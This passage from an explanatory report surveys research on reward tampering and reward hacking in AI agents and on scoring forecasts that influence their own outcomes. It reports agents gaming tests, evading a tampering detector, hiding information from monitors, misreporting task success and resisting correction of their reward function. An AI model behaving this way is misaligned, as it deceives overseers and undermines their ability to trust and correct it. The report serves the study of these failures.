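The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. An agent with protected rewards gains nothing by moving them, but it still disturbs them in 6% of episodes. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate.

Replacing rewards with approval accounted for most of the improvement. With the policy-gradient method, this change alone cut tampering from 78% to 18%. The agent trained on rewards went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The one trained on approval without decoupling collected apples until its route happened to pass a block, which it then picked up. It did not seek out blocks because training did not credit a step with later readings.

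How much decoupling helps should therefore depend on how often the agent can tamper right away. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where the corruption was larger than the true rewards, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the supervisor's score every time, while ordinary approval did so in 35% of them. A release agent with write access to the log is in a similar position, since it can tamper at any point by running a single command.

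The detector's results are a reason not to rely on penalties. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent trained without it, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The researchers doubt that the blocks satisfy the condition in their proofs, so the method seems to work even when the condition isn't fully met. The main results come from only two training runs per method, though, and most runs took about 100 million steps, which is more actions than any person could rate.

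### MONA and approval by foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, on language models. The supervisor rates the action the agent actually took, so approval is not decoupled. The rating is based on how useful the action is likely to be, and the supervisor does not check its results. Each step is trained on its immediate reward plus this approval, never on rewards from later steps.

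The agent can still gain by fooling the supervisor about the current step. But it has no incentive to set up a trick that pays off later, even one the supervisor would never detect. Farquhar and colleagues call this second kind of trick multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward.

In the first MONA experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to exploit this gap. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA wrote a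 program that sorted the list. It received the same rewards for each step and ended with a lower measured score, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second experiment, the agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. In the invented data, nationality predicts the right answer every time, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score rose above what an agent could achieve without knowing the nationality, and fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without that information, and the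 swap did not change its score.

The agent conveyed nationality through tone even in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded open mentions of it, so the monitor's penalty for such mentions may not explain the behaviour. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third experiment uses a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in for two rewards. MONA agents pushed in a single box, while agents trained to plan far enough ahead blocked the camera. MONA also worked on an agent that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it did not succeed there just because the agent never found the trick.

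All three environments made cheating easy to find, and in the programming experiment the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. The results are good evidence that the incentive matters, but they do not show how often the problem would arise in ordinary use.

### When approval depends on the outcome

The benefit of MONA can disappear if the supervisor looks ahead too accurately. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a separate model that stayed fixed during training. That model made the loan decision, and they used the score for its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the other model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

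A prediction market could cause the same problem if the supervisor relied on its prices. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly expect a high score, and the supervisor would reward the summary without knowing why they expected it. Decoupling would not help, because the supervisor would still be rewarding the wrong thing even if the rating reached the agent uncorrupted.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests a more practical kind of approval on the same grid. In the data released with the original study, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under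 perfect approval.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything rarely gets the chance to cheat. Heath acknowledges this, and also notes that the run lasted 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiment. With longer training, the agent might become competent or might learn to cheat.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that developers probably did not need MONA yet, because they could still detect and patch most cheating. That advice is now partly out of date. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that AI agents now often cheat on the automated tests that check their work, sometimes even while citing the instructions not to. But MONA would not stop all of this cheating, because an agent can hard-code the expected answers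 in a single step. *MONA*, a blog post about the method by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, reports that some MONA agents did this. In that experiment, a penalty for long programs removed the advantage of hard-coding.

### The price of approval

A supervisor who judges actions in advance will reject some good ones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because the supervisor would not have approved of it.

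Even so, the agent can become better than its supervisor. Suppose the approval for each action equals the score an expert would be expected to get by taking over afterwards. An agent that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert, because it could have copied the expert's choice at every step. But the proof holds only if the approval correctly estimates the expert's future score, and a person's estimate may be wrong.

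Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder. She has to rate actions the agent may never have taken, so she often has no result to look at. If the release agent asks whether it should have rewritten the installer, she has to imagine the rewritten installer.

A supervisor may also be open to persuasion. A commenter on the MONA blog post worried that the agent would learn to produce actions that look good to its judges but achieve nothing. One reply suggested showing the supervisor the immediate result of each action. If an agent trying to book a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, the supervisor would see the wrong page and could approve of going back.

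This would prevent many simple mistakes, but it also gives the agent a new way to influence the rating. If the supervisor looks at the release log after each step, the agent can raise its approval by editing the log during that step. The harm it can do also depends on what counts as a step. A supervisor can assess a single edit fairly easily, but a step that covers a whole afternoon's work gives the agent time to edit the log and hide the evidence. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the agent could not do anything unacceptably dangerous in one.

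Approval is a particularly poor substitute for outcomes when the task is forecasting. Suppose a release has a 0.6 chance of shipping on time, but the supervisor believes the chance is 0.8 and gives more approval to forecasts closer to her own. The agent will learn to forecast 0.8, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6. More training would not correct the error, because training never uses the outcome.

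A company could instead score the forecast against the outcome and reward each piece of work only by approval, without crediting any step with another step's reward. Sabotage would then earn nothing from an earlier forecast of failure. Neither research team tested this arrangement, and the forecast itself could still influence the outcome. If the agent reads its own forecast of 0.02 before starting work and puts in less effort, the release becomes more likely to fail, and training rewards the forecast that helped cause the failure. The company would therefore have to hide the forecast from the agent during the work, as well as from its managers.

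## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward

A supervisor's approval is a poor guide to whether a forecast is accurate, so a company may prefer to reward its agent for outcomes. It can still remove the incentive to tamper by changing which effects of an action count towards the agent's objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares several such designs. It analyses each one with a causal influence diagram, which shows the ways an agent's decisions can affect its reward.

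### Drawing an agent's incentives

In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the state of the software. An arrow shows that one thing can affect another.

The release agent's diagram has its action on the left, its reward on the right, and two circles in between. One circle is the state of the release, and the other is the reward function, the program that turns information about the release into a number. If the agent can edit that program as well as the software, the diagram contains two routes:

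action → state of the release → reward

action → reward function → reward

The company wants the agent to earn its reward by getting the software shipped, but an agent that maximises reward will use whichever method brings more reward.

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path in the diagram from the agent's action to the reward. Deleting the arrow from the action to the reward function would therefore remove any such reason to edit the program. An arrow means only that an effect is possible, so a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists. Ruling one out also requires that the developer has left out no arrows.

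### Tampering with the function or with its input

The release agent could rewrite the scoring program so that it always returns the maximum. Everitt and colleagues call this reward function tampering, which also includes manipulating the feedback that trains the function. The agent could instead edit the release log that the program reads. This is input tampering, or measurement tampering, and whoever interfered with the Paris temperature sensor did the same thing.

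Tampering with the reward program or the information it receives differs from exploiting a mistake in the reward function. If the program checks only whether a file with the right name exists, the agent can submit an empty file. This exploits a badly written rule but leaves the program and its information intact. The designs in this section do not fix badly written rules.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially gives a point for each rock and subtracts one for each diamond. If the agent walks past the user, the reward function is corrected. The agent can also step on two tiles that reverse the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary agent makes both worth points, then pushes them all into the goal area.

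### Judging the future by today's function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation. An ordinary agent at time *k* maximises the sum of its future rewards,

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time *t* and Θₜ is whatever reward function is in place by then. The redesigned agent maximises

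Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

so it rates every future state by the function it has now.

Suppose the release agent's reward program gives a reward of 1 if the software ships. The agent can help, which raises the chance of shipping to 0.95, or it can rewrite the program to give a reward of 10 in every case, which leaves the chance at 0.6. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 0.95 from helping and 10 from rewriting. An agent that uses the current program to score both options expects 0.95 and 0.6, so it helps.

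If someone changes an agent's reward function, the agent will pursue something else afterward. An agent that plans for this has a reason to protect its present function, even from its designers. In the grid, it avoids the user who would correct its reward function and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version that plans as if its present function would always govern its actions. This version neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

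A developer who expects to find mistakes in the reward function should want the version that accepts corrections, while one who worries more about accidental damage to the function might prefer the version that protects it. The choice of learning algorithm may determine which version results, even if no one intended it. Everitt and colleagues cite work suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore future changes to their reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, tend to produce agents that guard against such changes.

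The design also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people or other agents can read the function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to look more cooperative.

The idea is harder to apply to a language model trained by trial and error, because such a model may never use its reward function to evaluate imagined futures. The developer could score the model's work with a copy of the reward function that the model cannot reach. But this is ordinary security, and Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working as agents become more capable. They leave practical training algorithms based on their design principles to later work.

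### When the function receives false information

Current-reward-function optimisation does not protect the release log. If the agent changes the log to read "shipped", the current reward program will read the false entry and give the full reward. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, and the unaltered reward function counts the pictures as diamonds.

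One of two remedies that Everitt and colleagues consider is to give the reward function the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so that it can withhold the reward after an edit to the log. They point out that such a function exists whenever a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, because the function could reward only that sequence. But anyone who knew the sequence could program it directly. A useful version would have to detect tampering in histories that its designers did not anticipate.

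The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that has faked a log entry presumably still believes that customers have received nothing. If the reward depends on that belief, the agent gains no reward from the fake entry.

This method works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The same numbers, (0.9, 0.1), could mean a 90% chance of shipping in one version of a model and a 10% chance after retraining. The agent must also sometimes see evidence of the real outcome. If all its information about releases comes from the log, it may learn to represent only the log's contents and form no separate belief about the software. The method is better suited to a bonus for shipping than to a forecasting score, because the score would compare the agent's forecast with its own belief about what happened.

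### The child who chooses which parent to ask

The developer may not have a finished reward function to protect. Some agents learn what people want while they work, so they can influence what they learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent would give a definite answer, which would become the child's goal. Success is worth 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

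If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking. The child picks a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and the banker's goal is worth more. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. A child with a riggable goal would ask the mother even if asking her lowered the reward by a point under either career, because 9 is still more than 1.

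If the parents always agree but the child does not know what they will say, the child can learn the answer by asking but cannot change it by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of process *uninfluenceable*, because the right reward function depends on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

An awkward case falls in between. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. With or without the swap, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is not riggable. But after a swap the agent always wants its own side to lose, which is far easier to arrange.

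Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father is closer to the agent than the mother is, but the mother's answer counts as correct. An agent that has not asked either parent gives each career a weight of one half. The table compares an agent that adopts the answer of the first parent it asks with one that always uses the answer the mother would give.

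| What the parents will say | True reward if the first answer counts | True reward if the mother's answer counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent knows what its mother will say but still walks over to ask her, because the banker's goal counts fully only after it asks. In the second, it knows that both parents will say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money, which counts for half its value to a banker as long as the agent has not asked. In the third, it asks its father, who is wrong half the time, because he is nearer.

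The agent that uses the mother's answer is an example of a general repair. Armstrong and colleagues compare this repair to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that does not change what the person would have written. The counterfactual oracle uses the same idea.

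This design makes the agent harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process to be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs, so people have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it in the imagined world.

The release agent might face the same choice as the child. Suppose one manager counts a test version as shipped and another insists on a full release. If the agent can choose which manager decides whether the product has shipped, it can pick the one with the lower standard. The company can easily prevent this by naming the deciding manager before the agent starts work.

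### Ignoring effects through a chosen route

Recusal rules deny a party any gain from its influence over an event. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the closest formal counterpart for an AI agent. The developer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Examples include a person's political views and a market price, which may be illegal to move deliberately. The agent gets no credit for any effect that runs through the delicate part.

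In the calculation, each action *a* competes against a default action *ā*. The agent estimates the total reward

U(*a*, Z_*ā*),

where Z_*ā* is the state that the delicate part would have been in after the default action. Everything else responds to *a* as usual. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed this kind of calculation in 2016, mostly for single decisions, and Farquhar and colleagues extend it to plans with many steps.

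Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this design with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent evaluates every plan as though the person were still standing there. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It can respond to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

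Several earlier designs fit this scheme. In current-reward-function optimisation, the delicate part is the reward function, which the agent holds fixed at its present value. In decoupled approval, the delicate part is the feedback mechanism, and the comparison is a sample drawn independently from the agent's own policy.

A path-specific objective does not prevent unintended effects. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Marking the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it, and even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only where careless influence is unlikely to do harm. That may be true of a scoring program, which an agent will rarely rewrite by accident,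 but it is less likely to be true of a software release, where many careless edits can break the build.

### When the useful work takes the excluded route

The method is hardest to apply when the agent's honest work affects its reward through the delicate part. Suppose the company gives the release agent a bonus of 1 if the log reads "shipped", and marks the log as delicate. The construction in Farquhar and colleagues' proof cuts every arrow into the delicate part, including the one from the software to the log, since the agent can also affect the log through the software. The calculation then uses the log that would have existed if the agent had left the release alone, which reads "shipped" with probability 0.6.

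| What the agent does | Expected bonus in ordinary training | With every arrow into the log cut | With only the agent's direct arrow cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the release alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Helps | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Sabotages | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Edits the log | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Cutting every arrow removes the gain from editing the log, but it also removes the agent's reason to ship the software. The last column looks much better because helping earns the most. However, the agent can still affect the log through the software, for instance by shipping an empty build that the log records as a release. The company would also need to know what the log would have contained without the edit. If it had a record of that, it could base the bonus on the record and skip the calculation.

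The method is more useful for separating two rewards that depend on the same event. The company could cut the arrow from the release to the forecasting score and keep the arrow from the release to the bonus. In ordinary training, the bonus must exceed 0.03 to outweigh the improvement in Brier loss from sabotage. With the first arrow cut, sabotage no longer improves that loss, so any bonus above zero makes helping the better choice.

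This design again makes the forecast less useful, since the agent would do best by reporting 0.6 even if its work had raised the chance of shipping to 0.95. Managers who wanted to know whether the software would ship would need another forecast, and the agent would not be rewarded for getting that one right.

The developer also has to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues note that for plans of more than one step, even experiments cannot generally reveal a path-specific effect, although a simulation can. A poor estimate may lead the agent to choose badly, but it gives the agent no reason to tamper as long as the estimate does not depend on what the agent does.

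### What models have done with scorers in reach

Experiments on recent models give some idea of how much tampering these designs would have to prevent. Most of these experiments measure reward hacking, which includes tampering but also exploiting bad rules and looking up hidden answers. The rates therefore overstate how often models falsified a record or changed a scoring program, although evaluators also miss some cases.

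*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some of the models then tampered with reward in the narrow sense, rewriting their own reward function without being trained to. They did this in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour.

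Cheating in the broader sense is now common enough to make some scores hard to interpret. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In some tasks the model obtained information about hidden tests or found the expected answer in hidden code. METR estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

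Rates of reward hacking vary widely between tests, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, warns against pooling them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, while *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers ordinary work in 25 scenarios, such as freeing space in a shared file store (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, includes coding problems with no legitimate solution. *Reward Hacking* summarizes the card and gives the results.

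| Test | Share of cases with cheating |
|---|---|
| *BAITBENCH* | Kimi K2.5 20.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 76.1% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Claude Opus 4.5 0%, DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9% |
| Impossible coding problems, from *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 45.0% |
| Ordinary work, from Gray Swan and Faisal | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

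Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice, with rates of 76.1% and 45.0%, so a single rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test. Rates vary partly because some tests are harder than others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on text games and found that most of them cheated more as the games got harder.

The newest OpenAI models do much better on some tests. One OpenAI evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and tests whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without OpenAI's product safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

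In a small experiment reported in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), Hoang told GPT-6 Astra that the test measured its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that called for the model's own reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from ambiguous instructions, though that does not explain why the model failed to disclose the engine.

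Serious cases seem to be less frequent in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% and severe evasion of monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete, which a release agent scored on its test results could also do.

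### Instructions, examples and penalties

Telling a model not to cheat helps, but how much it helps varies widely. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt stressing valid methods lowered the cheating rate by only 6 percentage points. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When the prompt did not mention cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. The strictest instructions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

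The example of other agents can matter more than instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier submissions, where 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

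These agents were not in training, so they had no future reward to gain by cheating, but they may have learned to cheat during training. *EvalSafetyGap* compares DeepSeek-V3, which cheated in 0.6% of cases, with a version given additional reinforcement learning, which cheated in 13.9% of cases on the same test. A single pair of models is only suggestive evidence, but it fits the idea that rewards in training can teach cheating. If so, a company that removes the incentive only after training may still get an agent that edits the log.

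Penalising cheating during training can teach a model to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and tests an alternative. When a monitor detects cheating, the method stores what the model learns from the attempt in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete after training. In the experiments, this also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. The models were small and the monitors simple, so nobody yet knows whether the method would confine what a larger model learns from cheating to the separate parameters.

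## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of excluding them

Most of the designs so far deprive the company of a useful forecast, either by hiding it or by leaving out the effect of the agent's own work. Another option is to keep the forecaster that can influence the outcome, let people read its predictions, and change how it is scored. Hudson proposes a joint scoring rule that scores each forecaster only on the margin by which it beats a rival on the same question.

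### A forecast that moves its own event

Oesterheld and colleagues model a forecaster whose only influence is the forecast itself. If it announces *f*, the event happens with probability *p*(*f*). They count a forecast as honest if *p*(*f*) = *f*, which makes it self-fulfilling. At least one such forecast exists if *p*(*f*) has no jumps. There is only one if *p*(*f*) changes by at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of any change in the forecast.

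Suppose a release has a 0.6 chance of shipping when the forecast is 0.6, and each extra ten points of forecast encourages the engineers enough to add four points to the real chance:

*p*(*f*) = 0.6 + 0.4(*f* − 0.6).

The only self-fulfilling forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier loss of 0.24. If the forecaster announces 0.8 instead, the chance rises to 0.68 and the expected loss is

0.68 × 0.32 + (0.8 − 0.68)² = 0.2176 + 0.0144 = 0.232.

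The exaggeration adds 0.0144 to the loss by making the forecast less accurate, but subtracts 0.0224 by making the release more predictable. A forecast of 0.8 gives the lowest possible loss, so a forecaster that minimizes its loss will be wrong by 12 percentage points.

Switching to another proper scoring rule would not solve the problem. For every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest forecast is best when forecasts have no influence), Oesterheld and colleagues show that there are cases where the only self-fulfilling forecast is not the best. They also prove that if *p*(*f*) is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best forecast is almost never self-fulfilling, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. This is because a tiny exaggeration barely reduces accuracy, since the error is squared, but changes the event's predictability in proportion to its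 size.

For the Brier loss, the error of the best forecast is at most α|*f* − ½|, where α is the strength of the influence. In the release example, this bound is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the error above. A forecast is never more than 0.5 away from ½, so the error never exceeds α/2.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with the influence drawn at random. In the 948 runs that finished, the straight-line distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of runs. Because the influence in these runs is invented, the figures do not measure how far off real forecasts would be.

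Some events have several self-fulfilling forecasts. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate if published. Under the Brier loss, 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09, so a forecaster has no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, even though 0.1 would probably save the bank.

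### Better formulas and audits

With only two outcomes, a designer can use an exponential scoring formula to bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one. But the formula then penalizes misreports very unevenly. To keep the error in the release example within one percentage point, it has to penalize a small misreport near two-thirds almost 800 times as heavily as the same misreport near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every formula with such a guarantee is similarly uneven, and they expect that a model trained on one could forecast much worse where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no formula can make the error arbitrarily small.

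*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit that penalises the forecaster for departing from the probability the event would otherwise have had. If the expected penalty in the release example is (*f* − 0.6)², the best forecast falls from 0.8 to about 0.63. A heavier penalty brings it closer to 0.6, but it never reaches 0.6 as long as the forecaster is also scored for accuracy. Chan therefore suggests replacing the accuracy score with a flat fee and keeping the audit. This scheme depends entirely on the auditor knowing the right probability, and a company with such an auditor would have little need for the forecaster. Chan also leaves open how to impose an audit penalty on an AI system.

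A developer could instead train the forecaster as though its forecasts had no influence, by repeatedly correcting it with published results, as in the example of the fictional company. This process can only end at a self-fulfilling forecast, and the forecaster gains nothing by preferring one over another. But the starting point determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, training ends at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6 and at 0.1 if it starts below.

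### A forecast for each action

Forecasts often change events by changing somebody's decision, so a company can ask for a *conditional forecast*, which gives a separate probability for each action the decision-maker could take. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. The counterfactual oracle's forecast is a special case in which the action is to leave the answer unread.

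Hudson illustrates the advantage with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which denies the patient the care. A pair of forecasts, 90% without extra care and 20% with it, would be correct whatever the hospital decided.

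*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a causal diagram to work out when a forecast of the outcome under each action can be correct. If the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action, the outcome has a fixed probability under each action, and that probability is the correct forecast. If the diagram also lets the forecast affect the outcome in another way, some situations that fit the diagram have no correct forecast.

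In the hospital, the condition would fail if nurses read the forecast and gave up on patients with a high predicted risk, because the forecast would then affect survival even after the doctors had chosen the treatment. The hospital would have to hide the forecast from the nurses or ask for separate forecasts that also specify what the nurses do. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be hard to justify in practice.

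### Lying about the action nobody takes

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may have a reason not to give it. Suppose a manager chooses between two release plans by picking the one with the higher forecast. Plan A has a 0.6 chance of shipping on time, and plan B has a 0.05 chance.

An honest forecaster leads her to choose A and has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. A forecaster that gives A no chance and reports B honestly leads her to choose B and has an expected loss of 0.0475. The false forecast doesn't add to its loss because nobody finds out what would have happened under A, and its forecast for B, the only one the company can check, looks excellent.

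Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster avoids this problem if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier loss, does not favour one outcome over another. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for decision-makers who respond to forecasts in other ways. For some of these decision-makers, an ordinary scoring rule rewards a false forecast even when it is about the action they take.

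A manager can get around the impossibility by making her choice partly random. Suppose she takes the plan that looks better nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten, then divides each loss by the probability of choosing the plan she took. On average, both plans then count fully towards the score. Honest forecasts have a total expected loss of 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875. Forecasting zero for A raises the total to 0.6 + 0.0475 = 0.6475, whichever plan she favours.

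However, she has to take plan B once in every ten decisions. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that a method which strictly rewards honesty about every action must give every action some chance of being chosen. The hospital would have to deny some patients the extra care even though it expected most of them to die. It could do this less often, but each case would then count for more in the score, and a developer would need much more training data.

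The manager could also abandon symmetry and reward success. Boeken and colleagues combine a reward for the outcome with a smaller reward for accuracy. If the forecaster gets 1 when the release ships, plus half of (1 − Brier loss), its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.38 = 0.98 for honest forecasts and 0.05 + 0.476 = 0.526 for lying about A. In general, the weight on accuracy has to be smaller than the difference in the probability of success between any two plans, which is 0.55 here.

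This is probably the simplest solution for a software release. It works less well when the decision-maker cannot put a number on what she wants, as in many questions of public policy. Hudson adds that the outcome might change the decision-maker's preferences or her ability to report them, in which case the payment would reward the wrong thing.

### Paying by the margin

Hudson's rule is symmetric, so nobody has to state the value of each outcome. Forecaster *i* receives

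*Sᵢ* = *s*(*fᵢ*, *y*) − the average of *s*(*fⱼ*, *y*) over the other forecasters *j*,

where *s* is an ordinary proper score, *fᵢ* is the forecast for the action taken and *y* is the outcome. With two forecasters and the Brier loss, each one earns its rival's loss minus its own.

How the manager chooses also matters. She judges each plan only by the more favourable of its two forecasts, then picks the plan that looks best. The table shows the expected results if both forecasters know the true chances of both plans.

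| Reports | Plan taken | Loss of forecaster 1 | Loss of forecaster 2 | Margin of forecaster 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Forecaster 1 gives A no chance | A | 0.60 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| Forecaster 1 gives B a 0.9 chance | B | 0.77 | 0.0475 | −0.7225 |
| Both give A no chance | B | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 |

If forecaster 1 alone lies about A, the manager still sees forecaster 2's honest 0.6 and takes A, which exposes the lie. If forecaster 1 exaggerates B's chance, the manager takes B, which also exposes the lie.

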